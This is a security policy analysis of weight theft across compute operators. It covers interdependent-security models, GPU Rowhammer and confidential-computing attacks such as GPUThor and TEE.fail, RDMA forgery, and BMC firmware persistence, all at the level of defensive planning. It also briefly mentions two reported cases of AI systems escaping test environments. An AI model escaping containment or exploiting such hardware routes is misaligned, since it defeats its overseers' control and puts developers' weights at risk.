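*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses baggage transfers between airlines to model any group whose members can harm each other by neglecting their own protection. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta. The bag reached the plane through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. Pan Am could have screened every bag its own passengers checked in without finding this one.

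Take two operators that each decide whether to spend *c* on security. An unprotected operator has a probability *p* of suffering a loss *L* from a direct break-in, and protection reduces this to zero. An unprotected partner adds a probability *q* of suffering the same loss through the partner, which the operator's own protection does nothing to prevent. A second break-in does no further damage. With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.3, *L* = 100 and *c* = 8, the expected cost to one operator is:

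| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator invests** | *c* = 8 | *c* + *qL* = 38 |
| **Operator does not invest** | *pL* = 10 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = 37 |

If the partner invests, the operator should invest when *c* < *pL*. If the partner doesn't, investing is worthwhile only when

*c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, which simplifies to *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

The second threshold is lower because an operator that has paid for protection may still suffer the loss through its partner. Here the thresholds are 10 and 7, and the cost of 8 falls between them. "Both invest" is stable, since an operator that stopped would pay 10 instead of 8. "Neither invests" is also stable, since an operator that started alone would pay 38 instead of 37. The operators can therefore be stuck paying 37 each when they could pay 8 each.

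A fine of slightly more than 1 for failing to invest would get both operators to invest, because investing would then be worthwhile even for an operator that expects its partner not to. Once both had invested, neither would pay the fine. A trustworthy promise from the partner to invest would also work. But if protection cost 12, each operator would prefer to skip it even when the other invested, although both investing would cost each of them 12, compared with 37 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises aren't enough to solve it because each operator gains by breaking its own.

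The value of *q* in this example favors the argument because it makes an unprotected operator more dangerous to its partner than to itself. That can happen with luggage, but for computer networks, Kunreuther and Heal assume that an intruder must enter an unprotected machine before spreading from it, so *q* can't exceed *p*. With *q* = 0.08, the lower threshold rises to 9.2, so both operators would pay the 8 without any encouragement.

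The problem returns with more operators. With *k* unprotected partners, each able to pass on a break-in, the threshold is *p*(1 − *q*)ᵏ*L*. It falls to 8.5 with two unprotected partners and 7.8 with three, so a cost of 8 is not worth paying once there are three. Among seven operators, the number of outside operators that Anthropic uses, nobody would invest if nobody else did. But if four committed to investing, each of the other three would have only two unprotected partners and would invest too. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, showed that the smallest group able to tip the rest into investing is also the cheapest. This is encouraging for common practice, because a few large operators or customers might be enough to start it.

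Three of the model's assumptions fit AI clusters badly.

- **Operators can check what comes from their partners.** Kunreuther and Heal mention that one airline, El Al, did screen transferred bags. A developer can similarly demand attestation from a remote server or check the gradients it sends. The better such checks work, the less the other operators' security matters. They also change the incentives. In *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008), strong protection leads to free riding, because an agent in a well-protected network has little reason to pay for its own.
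- **The operator doesn't bear the whole loss.** If a thief takes Claude's weights from a neocloud, Anthropic loses far more than the neocloud does. An operator that bore a tenth of the loss in the example would compare a cost of 8 with an expected loss of 1, and wouldn't invest whatever its partners did. Grunewald and Gershovich make a related point about costs to society in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.
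- **Attackers choose their targets.** Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, showed that this gives agents a reason to spend too much, because better protection at one place sends the attacker somewhere else. A burglar alarm has the same effect on the neighbors.

*Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) contains the model closest to the case of stored weights. Agents share confidential documents with their contacts, and an attacker breaches one agent and takes every document it holds. Even an agent with perfect security can lose a document, because others have copies. When the attacker picks a target at random, the agents always invest too little in security. When the attacker picks the best target, the agents invest too much if they share few documents and too little if they share many. Machine learning weights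 held by many operators look like this last case. The fit is imperfect because every agent in the paper's model owns a secret, whereas a cloud operator mostly stores someone else's.

### Weights at six sites

These models explain what operators will choose to do, but not whether common practice reduces the risk more than hardening one site. Simple probability can answer much of that question.

Suppose a developer keeps a copy of its weights at each of six sites, and each site independently has a 5% chance of being breached over some period. A thief needs only one copy, so the chance of theft is the chance that at least one site is breached, which is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5%. Eliminating the risk at one site reduces this to 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%. Halving the risk at all six reduces it to 1 − 0.975⁶ = 14.1%.

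This comparison isn't quite fair, because halving the 5% risk at each of six sites removes 15 percentage points of risk in total, while perfecting one site removes five. Perfecting three sites would bring the chance of theft down to 14.3%, almost the same as halving the risk everywhere. Common practice is therefore the better choice if halving the risk at six sites costs less than perfecting three. That seems likely if the work consists of ordinary measures that one team can design once for every site, since the last few percent of risk at any site are usually the most expensive to remove. Cutting each site's risk from 5% to 4.2% would be as good as perfecting a single site.

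The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Chance of theft now | After perfecting one site | After halving the risk at every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sites at 5%, independent | 26.5% | 22.6% | 14.1% |
| One site at 50%, five at 1%, independent | 52.5% | 4.9% if it is the bad site, 52.0% if not | 26.9% |
| Weights at one site only, at 5% | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Six sites with one common flaw, at 5% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |

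With one very bad site, hardening that site is far better than improving all six in proportion. But the developer has to know which site it is, because making any other site perfectly secure would barely reduce the chance of theft. A common minimum would also solve the problem. If every site had to keep its own chance of theft to 1% or less, only the bad one would have to change, and the overall chance would fall to 5.9%. "Common practice" can thus mean that every site improves or that every site meets a minimum, and when operators differ widely, most of the benefit comes from the minimum.

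A developer can also reduce the risk by keeping the weights at fewer sites, even if no operator improves its security. Using three sites instead of six reduces the risk as much as making three of the six perfectly secure, and if the developer can manage with two, the risk falls to 9.8%. Using fewer sites leaves the developer with less computing capacity.

The case for common practice is stronger if the attacker studies all six sites and makes one attempt, at the easiest. If an attempt at any site has a 5% chance of success, perfecting one site doesn't reduce the attacker's chances, because the attacker can choose another. Halving the risk at every site reduces them to 2.5%.

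### When every operator has the same flaw

In the bottom row of the table, a flaw common to all six sites leaves the chance of theft at 5%, much lower than the 26.5% from six independent risks. Independent risks make theft more likely because the thief needs to break into only one site, and six different systems offer six separate chances.

This conflicts with *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture, like a country that plants a single crop. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so an attack that worked on one computer worked on nearly all of them. The seven security experts distinguished redundancy from diversity, because spare machines protect against random faults but not against an attack that can also reach the spares. They proposed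 that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

Critics of monocultures were mainly worried about attacks that spread from machine to machine and bring down everything at once. If six sites each have an independent 5% chance of failing, all six fail together once in 64 million cases. If they share one flaw that has a 5% chance of being exploited, they all fail together once in 20. A monoculture is therefore much worse for a developer that fears losing all its computing power, or for a country whose rival AI companies all rent from similar operators. For the theft of one model stored at all six sites, it is worse only if it raises the chance of the flaw being exploited from 5% to above 26.5%, the chance that at least one of six independent sites is breached. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) pointed out that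 popular products attract more attackers, so some rise is plausible, but its size is unknown.

Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report, later qualified it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in firewalls, updates and settings. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and he judged one system locked down by experts to be far more secure than two managed by people with less expertise. Having two or three kinds of software also gives little protection compared with having hundreds, as South America does with potatoes.

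A workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers, produced a more useful way to divide the problem. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a report he wrote with Ken Birman, sorts attacks by the mistake they exploit:

- **Configuration attacks** exploit a bad setting. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everyone.
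- **Technology attacks** exploit an error in the software. Uniformity makes these worse, because every machine has the same error.
- **Trust attacks** start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that others place in it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker has more kinds of machine to choose from for the initial break-in.

The participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common but had no data to confirm this. They advised the Air Force to go ahead and to add artificial diversity, such as randomizing where each machine stores code and data in memory. An attack that depends on exact memory locations then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. A military command system may not be able to tolerate such crashes, but a training job can restart from its last checkpoint, so this is probably a good tradeoff for AI developers.

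Operators can also follow common practices without running common software. They could all agree to encrypt checkpoints with a separate key for each job while using different schedulers and storage systems. But Schneider and Birman warn that a successful standard is itself a kind of monoculture, and a mistake in a required interface would spread to everyone who complied. Even so, the monoculture argument is a much better objection to shared code than to shared rules. Some of the evidence in *CyberInsecurity* even favors common rules. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that had been fixed six months earlier, so prompt updates would have stopped it.

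### The case for a few very secure sites

The best argument against the claim is that a moderate improvement at every site achieves almost nothing against attackers that most operators have no hope of stopping. Suppose an intelligence agency can breach an ordinary site with 90% probability. If the weights are at six such sites, theft is practically certain. If common practice halved the risk at each site to 45%, the agency would still succeed 97% of the time. If the developer instead kept the weights at only one site and hardened it enough, the agency's chance would fall to 10%. These numbers are invented, but similar numbers give the same result.

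Varian's model of an attacker and a defender leads to a similar conclusion. The outcome depends on the difference between their efforts, and each side weighs what it stands to gain against the cost of each unit of effort. If the defender has more to gain relative to its cost, it makes just enough effort to deter the attacker. If the attacker does, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and still faces an attack. A developer might be able to afford that level of defense at one or two sites, but probably not at twenty.

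Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks*, model a defender who both designs and protects the network. In many circumstances, the best design was a star with all defensive resources at the center, but in others several hubs did better. A developer that decides where its weights go is in much the same position. Geer and colleagues also conceded that a society can protect unique, valuable targets by concentrating its forces around them, and argued that the danger of monoculture lay in the mass of ordinary machines. The one-building enclaves in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues likewise concentrate defenses around a valuable target.

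A uniform defense also gives attackers more reason to learn to defeat it. If forty operators use the same configuration, a state that finds a way through it can use that method against all forty. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models the use of AI in attack and defense. In that model, an attacker gains more from investing when the defender invests more, because there is more defense to wear down.

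The several replies vary in strength, and the one about secrecy is fairly weak. A single site draws the attacker's whole effort, and Grunewald and Gershovich point out that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. But a single site can be safer than several without being perfect. In the example above, a site that the agency could breach 60% of the time would still be safer than six sites that it could each breach 45% of the time.

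A more serious problem is that a developer can't concentrate the weights of a model that many sites serve to customers. Concentration works for unreleased models and for training runs that fit in one place, but the security of a released model still depends on the weakest site that serves it. Concentrating the weights also doesn't protect the computing power at the other sites, which intruders can hijack even if there is nothing to steal.

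Ordinary measures also have some value against states. According to the Air Force workshop's report, a state is unlikely to use a subtle attack where an obvious one works. Closing the obvious routes everywhere forces it to use rarer techniques, and each use risks revealing them. This makes an attack harder and riskier but doesn't prevent it, so it helps somewhat if the state has many targets and little if it wants one particular model.

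The claim is strongest for criminals and other opportunists who attack models served from many sites, and weakest for a state trying to steal an unreleased model. A developer facing both can reasonably keep its most sensitive weights at a few hardened sites and require the same minimum security everywhere else. The disagreement is then about how to divide the budget between these two measures.

### What would have to be measured

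Nobody knows the chance of a breach at each operator, which would be the most direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. The lack of confirmed cases doesn't show whether the risk per site is 5% or 0.5%, particularly since a competent thief would try to avoid detection.

Researchers can measure some of the other quantities. Testing many operators in the same way would show whether they are about equally weak, which favors improving all of them, or whether a few are much worse, which favors setting a minimum standard or moving the weights elsewhere. The same tests could show whether failures come mostly from bad settings, which a common configuration would fix, or from errors in common software, which that configuration might spread. Experiments on hardware and networks can show whether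 a developer's own checks can contain an untrustworthy operator. If they can, *q* is small and other operators' habits matter less.

Incident records could show how often a break-in at one operator spreads to another, but operators have reasons not to publish them. The companies themselves know how many sites hold each model's weights, and how the cost of halving the risk at every site compares with the cost of perfecting security at a few.

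## Experiments on accelerators, their memory and confidential computing

Researchers have tested accelerators against attacks by customers who run programs on the chip and by whoever controls the server that holds it. Most of these experiments used a few cards in a laboratory, but the results are relevant to many operators because a weakness in a chip's design is present in every copy sold.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

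A GPU's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly can drain charge from the rows beside it. If a cell loses enough charge before the memory's next routine refresh, its bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an Nvidia graphics card.

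One Rowhammer experiment used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, with its error correction switched off. The attacker was an ordinary user who took turns on the card with the victim. Hammering each of four memory banks for 30 hours flipped only eight bits, but a single flip was enough to cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.08%.

The damage is so large because a 16-bit weight has five bits for its exponent, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶. A weight of 0.01 becomes 655, far larger than the weights around it. Flips in less important bits made almost no difference. The published figure is the worst of 50 attempts, although eight attempts were usually enough.

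A developer would notice a model that gets everything wrong and could reload it, so the group's next attack is more worrying. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) aimed the bit flips at the GPU's page tables, which determine the parts of memory each program can reach. By corrupting its own entries, a program can read and write all of the card's memory. The team used this access to steal cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from other programs. They then gained full administrator ("root") rights on the host server, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is the hardware that restricts which parts of a server's memory a device can reach.

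Nvidia first advised turning on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* dates the advisory to July 9, 2025. After GPUBreach, Nvidia told the GPUBreach team it might update the advisory. Google paid the team a $600 bounty.

### What error correction changes

The A6000 appears to keep one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the card correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like one, in which case the card flips a correct bit and continues with wrong data.

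How well error correction works depends on how many bits the attacker can flip. A gigabyte holds *N* = 67 million 16-byte words. If *F* flips land on them at random, about *F*²/2*N* words receive two. GPUHammer produced 16 flips per gigabyte. At that rate, an attacker would expect about two such words in a million gigabytes, so error correction was a practically complete defense.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the same card with a more intense method and got about 114,000 flips per gigabyte. The number of flips rose 7,000-fold, so the expected number of double flips rose about 50 million-fold, to roughly 100 per gigabyte. The formula fits their data fairly well. On the A5000, the most vulnerable card, it predicts 266 double flips in the quarter of a gigabyte they hammered, and they found 306.

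With error correction on, the GPUThor team's A6000 crashed about once an hour, and each crash required a reset. The team also gained root on the host after four days of preparation and less than two minutes of attack. One version of the attack used a triple flip, which the card miscorrected without warning. The other used double flips. The card detected these but took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, long enough for the attack to take over a server with its IOMMU off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported this takeover on four card models, but the team had error correction on for only one.

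Nvidia published new guidance in August 2026, which OSG (2026) passed on to the research computing sites it coordinates. The guidance recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together, watching for unusual error counts and resets, and reviewing who shares a GPU. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. That is true of the double flips, but the triple flip worked with the IOMMU on. There is no CVE, and a driver update alone does not fix the problem. A complete fix would require new hardware with stronger error correction or better defenses in the memory itself.

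Large training clusters mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory, which the A6000 lacks. The Toronto group found no bit flips on two of these accelerators, the A100 and the A30, but this is only weak evidence that later attacks will fail. The first team to attack the A6000 found eight flips, and a year later the same card yielded thousands in every bank. According to Lin and colleagues in GPUBreach, Nvidia's notice suggests that its Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the main training chips, may also be affected.

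### Data left in memory

A program's data can stay in a GPU's memory after the program ends. If nothing clears it, the next program may be able to read it. Lin and colleagues cite *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), in which one program read another user's conversation with a language model from data left in the GPU's local memory, a small, fast store on the chip. The leak affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm but not Nvidia. The attacker has to run a program on the same chip as the victim.

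The defense is to wipe memory before anyone else can use it. For a customer that rents whole servers, this matters mainly at the end of the lease. Accelerator memory loses its contents without power, so switching the server off between customers is an easy precaution. Checkpoints on the server's flash drives remain after a shutdown, so the operator or the departing customer has to erase them separately.

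### Disturbing the power supply

Tenants who use separate chips may still share a power supply. In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) wrote programs that switch a GPU between heavy load and near-idle thousands of times a second, so that its power draw swings at the same rate. The programs need only an ordinary customer's privileges. On single cards, they measured up to 6,000 swings a second. On an A100, the rate reached 5,000, with swings of 135 watts. They also hid the swings in the training of a small language model, which made them slower but larger.

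The physical test used six GPUs on an 8-kilowatt system that drew about 40% of its power from simulated solar panels. The servers' power supplies absorbed most of the fast swings, but the backup power unit converted some of the disturbance into slower swings. The ripple in the backup unit's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the suggested limit.

The alarming results come from simulations. In a one-megawatt local grid that gets 90% of its power from solar panels and similar sources, 1,000 synchronized GPUs raised the distortion of the current to 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%, and made the grid unstable. Ji and colleagues describe perfect synchronization as a worst case. The simulation also looks too harsh because their formula has the GPUs' combined power swing between 250 and −150 kilowatts, and real GPUs can't send power back to the grid. Bit2Watt therefore shows that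 a tenant can disturb power equipment, but not yet that one could black out a data center.

An attacker would also need a large share of the local load, about a quarter in this simulation, and few attackers could rent that much of a frontier training site. A frontier developer does use that much, and its ordinary training jobs also cause power swings. Ji and colleagues cite joint work by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia on smoothing these swings with software, GPU settings and energy storage in the racks. Those measures would probably help against an attacker too. Routine monitoring would not help much, since a typical rack power meter takes only one reading a second. The paper discloses no flaw in a specific product, so there is no vendor fix to wait for.

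### How GPU confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect customers from the operator. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied it on Nvidia's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Nvidia has published few details, so they reconstructed much of the design by intercepting what Nvidia's software exchanged with the chip.

The H100 needs the server's processor to help provide this protection. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory so that the operator's software can't read it. Intel and AMD sell processors that do this. The GPU then has to become part of the same protected area.

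When the GPU boots, several small security processors start one after another, and each new piece of firmware must carry a valid Nvidia signature before it runs. A firewall then blocks the host server from the GPU's protected memory and from nearly all of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register addresses from the host, and 1,042 returned a value. Nvidia has not documented what most of the registers do.

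Next, the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. All data between them passes through a buffer that the operator can read, so the sender encrypts or signs it first. The receiver checks it and decrypts it if necessary. Counters prevent the operator from replaying old messages. The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory because the GPU has to calculate with them. Their security there depends on the firewall and on how hard it is to probe memory inside the chip's package.

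Finally, the customer checks the GPU's attestation. Each GPU has a unique key fixed in its silicon during manufacture. A second key, derived from the first, signs a report on the GPU's firmware and settings. The customer's software traces the certificates back to Nvidia, asks an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and compares the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If every check passes, the customer can let the GPU start work. The customer no longer has to trust the operator's word but still has to trust Nvidia and the maker of the processor.

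### Weaknesses around the encryption

Gu and colleagues examined six paths that data take between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found no way to read a model's weights, but several paths leaked other information. An operator could see which management commands were in progress and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. The duration of a transfer could reveal its size. The channel that orders the wiping of freed memory uses unprotected signals. They could not assess the path used by CUDA, Nvidia's main programming software, because its code is closed. They reported the findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the exposed command information and disguising the timing of transfers.

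The processor's protections may be a bigger problem than the GPU's. The virtual machine has full control of the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues list a dozen papers from 2022 to 2026 that found flaws in AMD's or Intel's protections for virtual machines. Operators can fix many of these flaws by installing firmware updates.

TEE.fail, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published in October 2025, can extract the secret keys that a server's processor uses for attestation, even on a fully updated machine. The attacker needs physical access to place a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory, as SecurityWeek explains. The equipment costs less than $1,000. The interposer records only encrypted data, but the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted pattern. The attacker can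 therefore build a dictionary of patterns and their meanings, and eventually recover the keys.

TEE.fail lets an attacker use the stolen key to fake the virtual machine's attestation, without breaking the GPU's own encryption. The attacker can pair the fake with a genuine attestation from a different GPU because Nvidia's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The customer sees two reports that look valid and sends its data to an unprotected server.

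Neither AMD nor Intel plans to treat TEE.fail as a flaw. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD rules out a mitigation because the product is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position and notes that Wiretap, an earlier version of the attack, worked only on an older generation of its server processors, whereas TEE.fail extends to the 4th and 5th generations and Xeon 6.

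This fairly describes what the products promise, but it omits much of what a developer wants from them. An operator's staff, landlord and repair contractors can all touch the servers. An attacker doesn't need a careless operator to get a key, since anyone can buy a server and extract one at home. Getting a developer to send weights to the wrong machine is harder, and is easiest for an insider at an operator or a reseller. A developer could make this more difficult by recording the identity of every GPU at installation and accepting attestation reports only from those GPUs. That wouldn't stop an insider who uses a report from a GPU on the list, so attestation between companies also requires guarded buildings.

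### Protection for jobs that span many GPUs

Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but its confidential mode did not support several GPUs together, so they tested one at a time. Nvidia has since advertised encrypted NVLink connections for its Blackwell generation and protection across a whole rack for its successor, Vera Rubin. These features address the main gap inside a server or rack, but the H100 experiments did not test how well they work.

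A training job on 4,000 accelerators in eight-GPU servers would extend well beyond one rack and need about 500 confidential virtual machines, 4,000 valid GPU attestation reports and separate encryption for traffic between servers. An attacker who fakes the reports for one server can join the job and access the gradients and at least part of the weights. Current products also don't meet the SL5 draft's requirements. Developers can use confidential computing today as an extra barrier around individual servers or racks, but it doesn't justify training at a site they would otherwise distrust.

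### What could reach a frontier training run

Frontier developers usually rent whole servers, which rules out some of these attacks.

| Experiment | What the attacker needs | Risk to a developer that rents whole servers |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A turn on the same GPU | None from other customers |
| GPUBreach and GPUThor | Any program on a vulnerable GPU | Only from code the developer runs itself |
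| LeftoverLocals | A program on the same GPU | Low, if someone clears the memory between customers |
| Bit2Watt | A large share of the site's power | Possible outage, no theft |
| Leaks found by Gu and colleagues | Control of the host server, as an insider or intruder | Leaked command activity, possible interference |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server | Theft of whatever the developer sends to a falsely attested machine |

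A customer with a bare-metal server already has root, so GPUBreach and GPUThor give it nothing new on that server. They matter more inside the developer's own organization, where a researcher's account, a downloaded software library or an AI agent is supposed to have limited rights. Even there, attackers may have easier options. The Next Web mentions two cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI systems escaped their test environments, neither of which involved a hardware flaw. Renting whole servers also leaves the network hardware in place, and a compromised DPU is another possible route to weights in memory.

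Rowhammer is a fairly small risk for frontier training unless someone makes it work on high-bandwidth memory. It is a larger risk for the smaller models and development work that companies run on shared workstation cards. TEE.fail is the most relevant result here because it works when the customer can't vouch for the operator's staff, which is the situation confidential computing is supposed to handle.

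### One chip, many operators

An operator can't patch the memory on its GPUs, so everyone who bought a vulnerable model has the same weakness. OSG responded to GPUThor by telling its sites to list the GPU models and memory types they own. Individual cards vary in how easily their bits flip, but an operator that has already bought its cards can't avoid the problem by choosing different ones.

Operators control the error correction setting, and some choose badly. The GPUBreach team found two clouds that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. The provider that the GPUThor team used for three of its four cards offered no way to turn it on. Lin and colleagues report in GPUHammer that error correction slows machine learning on an A6000 by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory. An operator that competes on price therefore has a reason to leave it off.

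Operators would benefit from a common minimum standard that requires error correction and the IOMMU to be enabled and prohibits sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. These measures add little overhead and would have stopped every GPU Rowhammer attack published before GPUThor.

They would not have been enough against GPUThor itself. Only the chipmakers can fully repair the flaw, and the repair reaches operators only as they replace their hardware. This weakens the case for both common practice and hardening a single site, since neither can remove the flaw. Using different chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, would keep one flaw from stopping all of a developer's work, but it would also give a thief two designs to attack.

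## Research on interconnects and management processors

Researchers have found weaknesses in the fabrics that connect servers, in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and in data processing units (DPUs). A developer that rents whole servers does not share accelerators with other customers, but its servers may share a fabric with theirs. Each server also contains a BMC and often a DPU, and both can access the server from outside its operating system.

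### How RDMA authorizes a memory access

Before two servers can use RDMA, a program on one of them registers a region of its memory with the network card. The card issues a remote key (R_Key) for that region, and the program gives the key and the region's address to its partner, which includes both in every request. According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), a valid key and the right address are enough to read or write the region, with no further login.

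The memory region that an R_Key grants access to can be in an accelerator's memory. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards reach that memory without going through the server's main memory. In a training cluster, an R_Key can therefore give direct access to weights and gradients.

Controlling memory access with a key suits a supercomputer whose users trust each other. In a cloud, one tenant may be able to read another's data if a key leaks or if a program registers far more memory than its partner needs. Each request contains the key, so anyone who can read unencrypted traffic can copy it.

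### Forged RDMA packets

An attacker can also forge a message from a trusted partner. *NeVerMore* (2022) traces this to the design of InfiniBand, whose packets identify the connection they are going to but not the one they came from. An attacker who addresses a forged packet correctly can insert it into someone else's connection.

An earlier packet injection tool, from *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), needed administrator rights, but the attack in *NeVerMore* works for an ordinary user on the same machine as the victim. On normal internet connections, the operating system prevents this by blocking ordinary users from building raw packets, but RDMA programs bypass the operating system to save time. The attack also worked on some connections protected by IPsec, a standard way of encrypting network traffic.

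If several bare-metal tenants share a fabric, the older attack is more relevant to a frontier developer than the newer one, because every bare-metal tenant has the administrator rights that the 2021 tool required. The newer attack works from an ordinary account, which on a bare-metal server matters mainly inside the developer's own organization, as with the GPU Rowhammer attacks.

Researchers have proposed several defenses, and *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) reviews some of them. Bedrock uses programmable switches to drop packets from any sender that has not registered the connection, and a small program on each server checks which processes may use it. sRDMA encrypts the traffic. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests having a DPU issue short-lived keys for small regions of memory. The problem is still open, and *MTRDMA* (2026) proposes another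 way to isolate tenants when they set up RDMA connections. Operators can't simply switch on most of these defenses, so in practice much of the security depends on which machines can contact each other.

### Partition keys and the default partition

On Ethernet, operators usually separate tenants with virtual networks (VLANs). A switch labels the traffic from each port with a VLAN number and delivers it only to ports on the same VLAN. On InfiniBand, each packet instead carries a partition key, and the receiving network card rejects the packet if the key is not in the card's table. A central program, the subnet manager, fills in these tables.

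The difference matters on bare metal. The switch that applies a VLAN label is out of the tenant's reach, whereas the InfiniBand table is in a network card inside the server that the tenant administers. Partition keys therefore need help from other keys, which Nanos and colleagues describe:

| Key | What it controls | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| P_Key (partition) | Which machines can communicate | Tenants can find and contact each other |
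| M_Key (management) | Who may change a network device's settings | A tenant can try to change those settings, including partition tables |
| SA_Key (subnet administration) | Who may perform sensitive operations on the fabric's central records | A tenant may be able to add or remove records |
| R_Key (remote memory) | Who may read or write a region of memory | Another machine can read or change the data there |

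An InfiniBand fabric starts with a default partition that includes every machine. If an operator creates a private partition for a tenant but leaves the tenant's servers as full members of the default one, the tenant can still list other customers' machines and send packets to them. Nanos and colleagues found this mistake at two providers.

An active default partition removes the outer barrier to an intruder, leaving only the mechanisms that *ReDMArk* and *NeVerMore* attacked as protection. The intruder still needs an R_Key or a way into an existing connection to reach anyone's weights. The operator may not notice, because a training job can run normally with the default partition active.

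### What a BMC can do

HD Moore, who runs the network-scanning company runZero, presented a large study of BMCs at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains that anyone who logs in to a BMC can restart the server, replace its firmware, use its keyboard and screen remotely, and start it from a disk image of their choice.

*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that Nvidia researchers found in BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to many server makers. The researchers wrote working exploits for nine of them. With control of the BMC, they changed the server's startup settings and got a command line on its operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned startup code, was off on that server, but they showed that the BMC could also turn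 it off by writing directly to the chip that stores the startup settings.

On some HPE servers, the BMC can also read and write a 16-megabyte window of the server's main memory. Researchers used this access in 2019 to recover encryption keys from a server that ransomware had locked. Such access is harder to get on other manufacturers' hardware. In Moore's tests, moving from the BMC's firmware into the server was the most difficult step.

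An attacker can also go from the server to the BMC. Many servers have an internal channel to the BMC that requires no password, on the assumption that anyone with administrator rights on the server is entitled to manage it. In OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware, requests on this channel run with full administrator rights. A bare-metal tenant could use this access to add its own BMC account or replace the firmware, so the operator has to disable the channel before handing over the server.

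### Why reinstallation leaves the BMC untouched

Like other malicious firmware, an intruder's code on a BMC survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. The BMC also keeps its settings and user accounts on its own flash chip, so an account the intruder added survives too.

Malicious firmware on a BMC can survive an update because the BMC normally carries out the update itself and reports the resulting version. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found on HPE servers in 2021, faked the installation of updates and remained on the server. In 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated the same danger in a bare-metal cloud with an experiment called Cloudborne. The company put altered BMC firmware on a rented server, and the firmware was still there for the next customer, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

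### A flaw that attackers used

The best evidence that attackers exploit BMCs concerns CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. The firmware did not verify the origin given in a network request, so an outsider could pose as the server itself and get full control without a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives the flaw a severity of 10 out of 10 on the current scale and 9.8 on the previous one.

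Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. Two years earlier, it had found a similar flaw in the same login check. AMI's fix for the earlier flaw had worked, but it was unclear whether that fix had been incomplete or a later change had introduced the new flaw. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reported about 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the public internet.

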